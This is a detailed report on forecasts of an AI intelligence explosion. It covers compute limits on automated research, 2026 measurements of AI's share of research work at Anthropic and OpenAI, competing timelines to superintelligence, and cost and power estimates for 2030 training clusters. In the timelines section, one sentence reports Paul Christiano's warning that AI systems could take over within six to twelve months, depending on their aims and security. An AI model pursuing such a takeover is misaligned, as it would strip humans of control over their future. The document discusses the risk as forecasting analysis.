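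The two models differ in how they count experiments. A company that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of the same size, but no more than before if each experiment is ten times larger. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Aschenbrenner accepts that limited compute would slow automated researchers, but he expects them to use it much better than people do. They could think for longer about each experiment, make fewer mistakes and test more ideas on small models. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to large ones, and that further research might improve the method. But they acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, and consider the evidence mixed.

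There is some evidence that small models are a poor guide to large ones. In a 2025 paper that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency in the main stage of training grew about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only models large enough to use them, so progress would stop soon after training compute stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year, and they might look for different methods if compute stopped growing.

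*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a formula that falls between the two extremes. It gives thinking an exponent of 0.7 and physical inputs an exponent of 0.3, because labour makes up around 70% of spending on research and development. If physical inputs stay fixed, λ falls to 70% of its former value, and so does r. This lowers Ho and Whitfill's range for r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.84–1.33, which includes the threshold.

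AI research uses more compute than most fields, so even an exponent of 0.7 may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one-third, the range drops to 0.4 to 0.63, and growth fades. This calculation assumes that Ho and Whitfill's ratios apply to research effort as a whole rather than to researchers alone, which is one of the assumptions that need better data to test.

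The stock of chips is also growing. The world's AI computing capacity increases about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that can buy more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed in 2026 that this wider loop, which includes hardware research, could in principle accelerate. But it depends on building factories and other infrastructure, which takes years, so it supports a slower takeoff than the one in Aschenbrenner's forecast.

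### Slow steps and narrow gains

Research also includes steps that AI cannot yet do, and these limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. If AI made 90% of the work instantaneous and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, measured by the time it takes people now.

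Anthropic has already run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This gives the company a strong reason to automate more of the remaining steps, because each one now speeds up the whole process more than the last.

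*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. More efficient software gets more AI research out of each chip, while more capable software shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. In the paper's model, research requires every task to be done, so greater efficiency alone eventually leaves a large AI workforce waiting for humans to finish theirs. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the share of human-only tasks to keep shrinking. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it does not address the problem Whitfill and Wu raise.

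Some steps take time no matter who does them. Training a leading model can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, less than half the length of one such run. Developers could instead keep improving one model with further training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress that would allow. Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could also delay explosive growth, even after full automation.

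Even if AI does accelerate AI research, the acceleration might be brief. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI might improve the code very quickly, but could at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce "growth spurts" that stall when the remaining problems are harder to check.

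*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR has measured something similar in a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible. The contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. It then let six AI models work on the problem with budgets of up to $10,000, which would pay for about a 4% speedup by human workers. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The models started from a heavily optimised program, so few easy improvements were left.

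AI systems could become much better at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms while their judgment and ability to learn from few examples lagged behind. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would lead to superintelligence only if the gains later spread to most other cognitive tasks, though a narrow system could speed up that spread by discovering a better way for models to learn.

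### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI already does much of the research work at Anthropic, which rates its research tasks on a six-level scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 ("AI leads"), people provide only high-level supervision. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. AI led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work fully autonomously in any category Anthropic measured.

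The index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the research advances. AI's share of the work can rise because AI takes over work people used to do, or because cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to start projects that people would never have attempted. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

People still set the broad direction of research and make major decisions, such as whether to release a model. To test whether AI could take over some smaller choices, Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In one recent project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the direction.

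OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on AI. By November 2026 they were using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each human workday. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. But these figures measure effort, which the growth model rightly separates from progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which fits the slow growth he found in the company's real-work time horizon.

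Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. In November, METR reported a 1.9-fold speed-up, which came closer to that threshold. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR thinks AI systems used inside the company had probably contributed. The finding covers well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would show up first. Anthropic has since announced that it may soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

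Even if the pace really doubled, that would not show that growth had begun to sustain itself, because Anthropic could have added chips and staff at the same time. The test in the model is whether the pace keeps rising while chips and staff stay fixed, and no company has tried this.

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how close the loop is to the threshold. They measure ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, on which a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, so a 1% improvement in software adds about 0.065 points. With r equal to 1, growth sustains itself only if that improvement raises research effort by at least 1%, which means each point has to add about 15% to research effort.

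They put the actual figure at about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In early 2025, estimates of how much AI helped with engineering work varied and did not clearly show a gain. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. If there was no gain at the start, a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold rise. The engineers probably also overestimated their gain. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point.

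The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, so that r is 2.1, each point needs to add only about 7%, which is less than the engineers' estimate. But the threshold could also be higher, because r is lower if total research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

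Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, also conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate. Other researchers disagree about what comes next. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The staff have seen results that outsiders have not, but their employers' value depends on rapid progress.

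The companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. They also suggest a direct test of the compute objection, in which a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and then compare their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could do it more cheaply by varying the amount of AI labour instead.

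## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and why do they disagree?

Forecasts published in 2026 put very advanced AI between 2027 and about 2050, but few of those dates are for superintelligence itself. Forecasters more often date an earlier milestone, such as when an AI company no longer needs human programmers, and then estimate how long the remaining steps would take.

The AI Futures Project uses four milestones. An automated coder is so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence exceeds that level.

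In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) each gave a median date for the automated coder, the date by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The ranges are wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance each to arrival by June 2027 and arrival after October 2070.

In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported 2034 as the project's date for superintelligence. In November the project moved its dates earlier, mainly because of the speed-up METR had found at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

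Others expect a longer wait. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless developers try to slow down, though, he would be surprised if they had nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

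Some forecasts come from people whose companies or funds benefit when investors expect rapid progress. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic researcher Tao Lin personally expects "broadly superhuman AI" around the end of 2027, according to an interview covered in The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*. Aschenbrenner sent his forecast of superintelligence in 2028 to investors in his fund.

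| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median, probability or target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | Model and judgement |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029 | Model and judgement |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030 | Model and judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Several extrapolations |
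| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Several extrapolations |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 | Survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 2047, if before 2100 | Survey |
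| Aschenbrenner (interested party) | November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2028 | Letter to investors |
| Lin, Anthropic (interested party) | 2026 | "Broadly superhuman AI" | About the end of 2027 | Personal judgement |
| OpenAI (interested party) | 2026 | AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| Heads of three AI companies (interested parties) | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | Public statements |

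### Different events and different conditions

Forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because they are about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when a majority of its panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that can do at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations, across all sectors, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that replaced every researcher at OpenAI in 2027 could still fall short of this definition if it did legal work poorly or cost ten times as much as a good lawyer.

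The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes them earlier than the experts' overall forecast. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. If it does, experts put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

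The AI Futures Project's dates are instead conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Any real chance of a deliberate slowdown would make the unconditional dates later.

*AI 2027* takes its title from the year Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the single most likely for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come later.

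Forecasters also use the same words for different events. Zvi counts an AI that fully automates AI research as a form of superintelligence. Lin's "broadly superhuman" systems need only match the best human expert in almost every field, which is close to the AI Futures Project's definition of a top-expert-dominating AI. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose predictions Zvi describes, warns that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A takeover would depend on what the systems tried to do and how well people had secured them, as well as on their ability.

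### How one assumption moves a date

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how far the trend must go. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need before a company could do without programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that the AI would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human three years. In April he cut the three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

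Cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo estimates that the horizon doubles every four months, so this change alone moves the forecast arrival of the automated coder about six months earlier.

The speed of the trend matters more than the horizon required. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach one working year in September 2029 and three working years (6,000 hours) in March 2030. At Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of 5.5 months per doubling, it would not reach one working year until March 2031. His April median for the automated coder was mid-2028, earlier than all of these dates, so it depends on the doublings getting shorter as AI improves. The project says that people strongly disagree about how much shortening to expect.

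By August the project had added two other methods. One extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method assumes the excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

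The date for the automated coder depends heavily on how much AI already helps. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 4 brings the date forward to September 2027. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part in the study. With the same growth rate and requirement, starting from 1.04 gives a date in spring 2030, more than two and a half years later.

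The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, but its threshold for success is even harder to choose. In an earlier calculation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from the leading AI companies' combined revenue of about $20 billion a year. If that revenue grew 4.1-fold a year, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output, around the end of 2031. The project gave this result some weight but said it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI.

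Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three methods gave him similar dates. But he had guessed the main parameters of each method himself, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### Recent trends and longer history

The November revision relies heavily on one year of progress at one company. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's 1.9-fold speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

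Among the model's runs that match the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's staff surveys or its ratings of how much work AI does, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if the data came from several companies.

A result that was very unlikely under a model may mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at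 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Zvi, by contrast, thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing internally.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give recent trends much less weight. They expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. GPT-5 manages 25-minute tasks at that success rate, so reaching eight hours would take 4.3 doublings. That would happen by about January 2027 if task length doubled every four months, and by about January 2028 at the slower average rate since 2019. The experts' forecast allows for a considerable slowdown. It may be too cautious, because superforecasters and AI experts have underestimated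 progress before. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both groups did so over the previous 18 months.

Forecasters also have good reasons to move a model's dates later. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the automated coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for errors he couldn't identify. By August 2026, he thought the later date looked more accurate. Halstead likewise lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from his model's 70% to 60%. Lifland told readers of the AI Futures Project that, apart from the model's explicit parameters, his biggest difference with Kokotajlo was probably intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

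80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared the forecasts of five groups of experts. Every group had brought its dates forward in recent years, but none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

### How quickly research feeds back

Forecasters also disagree about how quickly an AI that can do research would lead to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, this depends most on how fast AI systems improve at "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising ideas and experiments. Before the August update, Kokotajlo's median value for this parameter was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Lifland calculated that replacing Kokotajlo's value with his own, with nothing else changed, lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. If the coder arrived in mid-2028, that would move superintelligence from mid-2029 to spring 2030.

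The feedback loop has less effect on when a superhuman AI researcher arrives. Lifland and colleagues still got a date in 2027 when they assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate, with no further acceleration from automation. That rate already includes whatever speed-up AI had provided by November, so the result depends on METR's estimate being about right. A forecaster could accept this result and still expect superintelligence to take years longer, if they thought diminishing returns or a shortage of compute for experiments would weaken the loop.

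The project has changed its model to make very fast progress less likely. Since August, developers in the model have had to train a new AI before they can benefit from better software. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that unknown steps which cannot run in parallel would make the move from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months. But the model leaves out automated research on hardware, which could shorten the slowest scenarios, so he capped the length of some of them.

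### Physical and social delays

An AI company could build a superintelligent system long before the rest of the economy changed. Lin expects broadly superhuman AI within about a year, but says that replacing physical labour would first require better robots and then billions of them. The risk expert Malcolm Murray says that real-world inertia will delay complete social change, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article. He also argues that AI would need many more practical skills for dealing with real-world complexity for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen.

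The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes only non-physical tasks, so a shortage of robots can't directly explain its median forecast of 2050. Slow adoption could still delay the date, since panel members might not agree that AI can do the work of lawyers and accountants until firms have used it for that.

Governments or companies could also slow AI development deliberately. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Lin wants companies to slow research to about a quarter of its current pace. If they did so at the start of 2027, a milestone otherwise due at the end of that year would arrive at the end of 2030.

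## How does a compute trend become a trillion-dollar, 100-gigawatt cluster?

Nearly all of these forecasts assume that developers will keep training models on larger and larger clusters. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated what that would require by extrapolating from the cluster that trained GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. He assumed that the largest cluster would grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Eight years at that rate is 4 OOMs, so the largest cluster of 2030 would have 10,000 times the capacity of GPT-4's.

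| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| About 2024 | 1 OOM | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| About 2026 | 2 OOMs | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| About 2028 | 3 OOMs | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
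| About 2030 | 4 OOMs | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner reached the $500 million starting cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two and a half years costs about $550 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each costs $250 million, and chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, so the total is about $500 million including the building, cooling, networking and power. Either way, the cost is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

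He assumed that each H100-equivalent would draw 1 kW in every year. An H100 chip draws 0.7 kW by itself, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates 1.4 kW with cooling, networking and storage. At 1.4 kW, the 2030 cluster would need 140 GW.

A cluster drawing 100 GW all year would use 876 TWh, about 21% of the roughly 4,250 TWh of electricity that the US produces annually. But data centres rarely run at full power all year. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, assumes in one estimate that they use 70% of their capacity on average. At 70%, the cluster would use 613 TWh, or about 14% of US production.

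US power plants could supply about 1,300 GW if they all ran at full output, but they average only about 485 GW because many stand idle or run below capacity much of the time. So 100 GW is less than 8% of their capacity but a much larger share of what they actually generate.

### What a trillion dollars would buy

At the 2022 price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner brought this down to about $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys roughly 35% more computation each year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $0.8 trillion after six years and $0.45 trillion after eight, the period his table covers. A 22% annual gain would be enough to reach $1 trillion in eight years.

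Some of the difference could be an allowance for rising costs. Aschenbrenner expected data centres to become more expensive because developers would have to pay for new power plants instead of buying electricity from existing ones. He also warned that his numbers were rough, and that $1 trillion might buy three times as much compute as he estimated.

His evidence on chip prices pointed to gains below 35% a year. Over the previous decade, the computation per dollar of the best AI chips had risen less than tenfold, or less than 26% a year, and he thought progress might slow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports faster gains since 2023, averaging 49% a year after inflation. The gains were uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rough doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Eight years at 49% would cut $5 trillion to about $0.2 trillion. But the 49% applies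 only to chips, and the rest of the cluster may not get cheaper as quickly.

The cost of buildings is harder to fit into Aschenbrenner's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a data centre costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, excluding computing hardware. At that rate, 100 GW of data centres would cost about $1 trillion, which is his entire total, with no money left for chips.

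Colossus, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in Memphis, gives a more realistic price for a complete cluster. It was the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with hardware worth about $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 MW. That is about $23 billion per gigawatt for the hardware, or $33 billion with the building. At that price, a $1 trillion cluster would draw about 30 GW, or about 6% of US electricity production, and a 100 GW cluster would cost $3.3 trillion. Cheaper chips would lower these costs, and Aschenbrenner thought Nvidia's profit margins might shrink.

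### Investment in all AI computing

The largest cluster would be only part of total AI investment. Several companies might build giant clusters, and they would also need chips to run their models for customers. Aschenbrenner separately estimated worldwide AI investment and the share of advanced chip production that AI would need. TSMC, the Taiwanese company in the last column, makes most of the world's advanced chips.

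| Year | Annual AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Chips, as a share of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| About 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| About 2028 | $2 trillion | About 100 million | 20% | About 100% |
| About 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | Four times |

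He assumed that total investment would roughly double each year and the capacity of the largest cluster would more than triple. He expected the largest cluster to take a growing share of the world's chips because fewer companies would be able to compete. In 2030, a $1 trillion cluster would account for one-eighth of that year's total investment.

The chip company AMD expected the market for AI chips to reach $400 billion by 2027, which Aschenbrenner took to imply more than $700 billion of total AI spending. His own forecast for that year was $1 trillion.

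The 100% in the power column is Aschenbrenner's estimate of worldwide AI demand as a share of US electricity production. Many of the chips would be in other countries, so the figure does not mean that AI would use all of America's electricity.

The power column appears to cover only the chips shipped in a given year. In 2028, for example, 100 million H100-equivalents at 1 kW each would draw 100 GW, or about 20% of US electricity production. Chips from previous years would still be running. If shipments double every year, the earlier chips together have about as much capacity as the latest year's, so total demand would be about twice what the table gives. However, Aschenbrenner again assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, which overstates demand if chips become more efficient.

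### Three lower estimates for 2030

Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from a larger set of machines. They collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, then estimated growth rates from 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The speed of these systems grew 2.5-fold a year, because they had about 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year and their power needs 2.0-fold.

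Starting from Colossus and its 200,000 chips, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips with the combined speed of 20 million H100s. It would draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion for hardware and another $90 billion for the building. They estimate that their data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and that one in ten of their hardware cost estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of three.

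EPRI forecast the power needed for a single training run. Its method starts with the growth of training compute and divides it by two factors that reduce the power required:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

EPRI assumed that each year training compute would grow 4.2-fold, runs would get 10–20% longer and hardware would become 33–52% more efficient. With values near the middle of these ranges, power grows by 4.2 / (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6-fold a year. Allowing for uncertainty, EPRI expected growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. From about 100 MW in early 2025, power would reach 4–16 GW by 2030. Epoch AI warns that this much power may not be available by then, especially at the top of the range.

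In a study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the leading models of 2025. Fourfold growth each year gives almost exactly that increase over five years. Epoch expects the necessary cluster to cost about $200 billion and the largest training runs to draw about 10 GW.

Epoch AI's projections depend on which 2025 model and cluster they start from. Its figure of 10^29 FLOP for 2030 is 1,000 times the compute of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, but only 200 times that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in the largest training run that Epoch knows of. Epoch also projects that power will grow 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, a run that drew 100 MW in 2025 would reach only 4 GW by 2030, and it would have to start at about 250 MW to reach 10 GW.

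| Source | What it forecasts for 2030 | Computing capacity | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Largest training cluster | 100 million H100-equivalents | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputer | 20 million H100-equivalents | $290 billion, including the building | 9 GW |
| EPRI | Largest training run | Compute grows 4.2-fold a year | Hundreds of billions of dollars | 4–16 GW |
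| Epoch AI | Largest training run | 1,000 times the compute of 2025's leading models | $200 billion | About 10 GW |

The three lower estimates are not independent, because Epoch researchers worked on all of them and the estimates share much of their data.

The forecasts also measure slightly different things. A training run may use only part of a supercomputer, and developers can spread one run over several sites. Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area. A 10 GW training run therefore doesn't require a single 10 GW data centre, which affects whether utilities can supply the power.

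### How efficiency changes the power estimate

Aschenbrenner's power figure is about ten times the others, largely because he kept power at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. He thought further gains in computation per watt would be fairly small once designers had fully specialised chips for AI. He also noted that cooling, networking and storage used about half the power.

Past efficiency gains were much larger than he allows for in his calculation. EPRI cites gains of 26% a year across a broad set of chips from 2010 to 2023, and 40% a year among nine widely used AI chips since 2019. Nvidia's B200 was 62% more efficient than the H100 of two years earlier, or 27% a year. Pilz and colleagues found gains of 34% a year for whole supercomputers, but they had to estimate the power use of many systems and assumed that chips always accounted for the same share of the computing equipment's power.

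Small differences in these rates matter over eight years. A gain of 30% a year multiplies computation per watt by 8.2, and 40% a year by 14.8. These gains would reduce the power needed from Aschenbrenner's 100 GW to between 7 and 12 GW.

That correction is too large, because 1 kW per H100-equivalent was already more efficient than 2022 hardware. Aschenbrenner put GPT-4's cluster at 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, but EPRI estimates that it drew 22 MW, or 2.2 kW per H100-equivalent.

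Data from 2026 provide a better starting point. Epoch AI reports that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre in November, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and that the largest data centres were approaching 1 GW. These figures imply about 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, so energy efficiency has improved by roughly 32% a year since GPT-4's cluster. Four more years of improvement at 30–40% a year would cut this to about 0.2 kW, and a cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents would then need 17–23 GW.

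Efficiency therefore explains most of the gap, even if the largest cluster grows as fast as Aschenbrenner expected.

### Cluster growth, longer runs and lower precision

Slower cluster growth explains much of the remaining difference between Aschenbrenner's forecast and that of Pilz and colleagues. The leading system they forecast for 2030 has one-fifth the capacity of Aschenbrenner's cluster and draws 0.45 kW per H100-equivalent, less than half his figure, so it needs about one-eleventh of the power. The costs differ almost entirely because of cluster size. Both forecasts imply about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, although Aschenbrenner's figure is meant to include the building.

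The growth rate depends on which machines a forecaster counts and how they are measured. Pilz and colleagues found that all leading systems, including government ones, grew 2.5-fold a year. Company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold, or 3.0-fold when measured at each system's fastest numerical precision. Starting from GPT-4's cluster, these rates would give 15 million, 28 million and 66 million H100-equivalents after eight years. Aschenbrenner's rate of about 3.2-fold would give 100 million.

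Recent construction doesn't clearly fit one forecast better than the other. Colossus 2 is three times as large as the system Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2026, and slightly larger than the 1 million H100-equivalents Aschenbrenner gave for about 2026. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would be somewhat above Pilz and colleagues' trend and well below the 10 million Aschenbrenner gave for about 2028.

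According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that rate continues from 1 GW in late 2026, the record will reach 16 GW in early 2030 and nearly 30 GW by the end of that year. Forecasts for 2030 can therefore differ by almost a factor of two just because they refer to different months. These figures cover whole sites, which may train several models and serve customers at the same time.

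Training compute has grown faster than the clusters. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compared with the 0.5 that Aschenbrenner used. Developers achieved some of this growth by training for longer. A 200-day run needs a cluster half the size of that for a 100-day run with the same total compute. The smaller cluster draws half the power for twice as long, so it uses the same energy.

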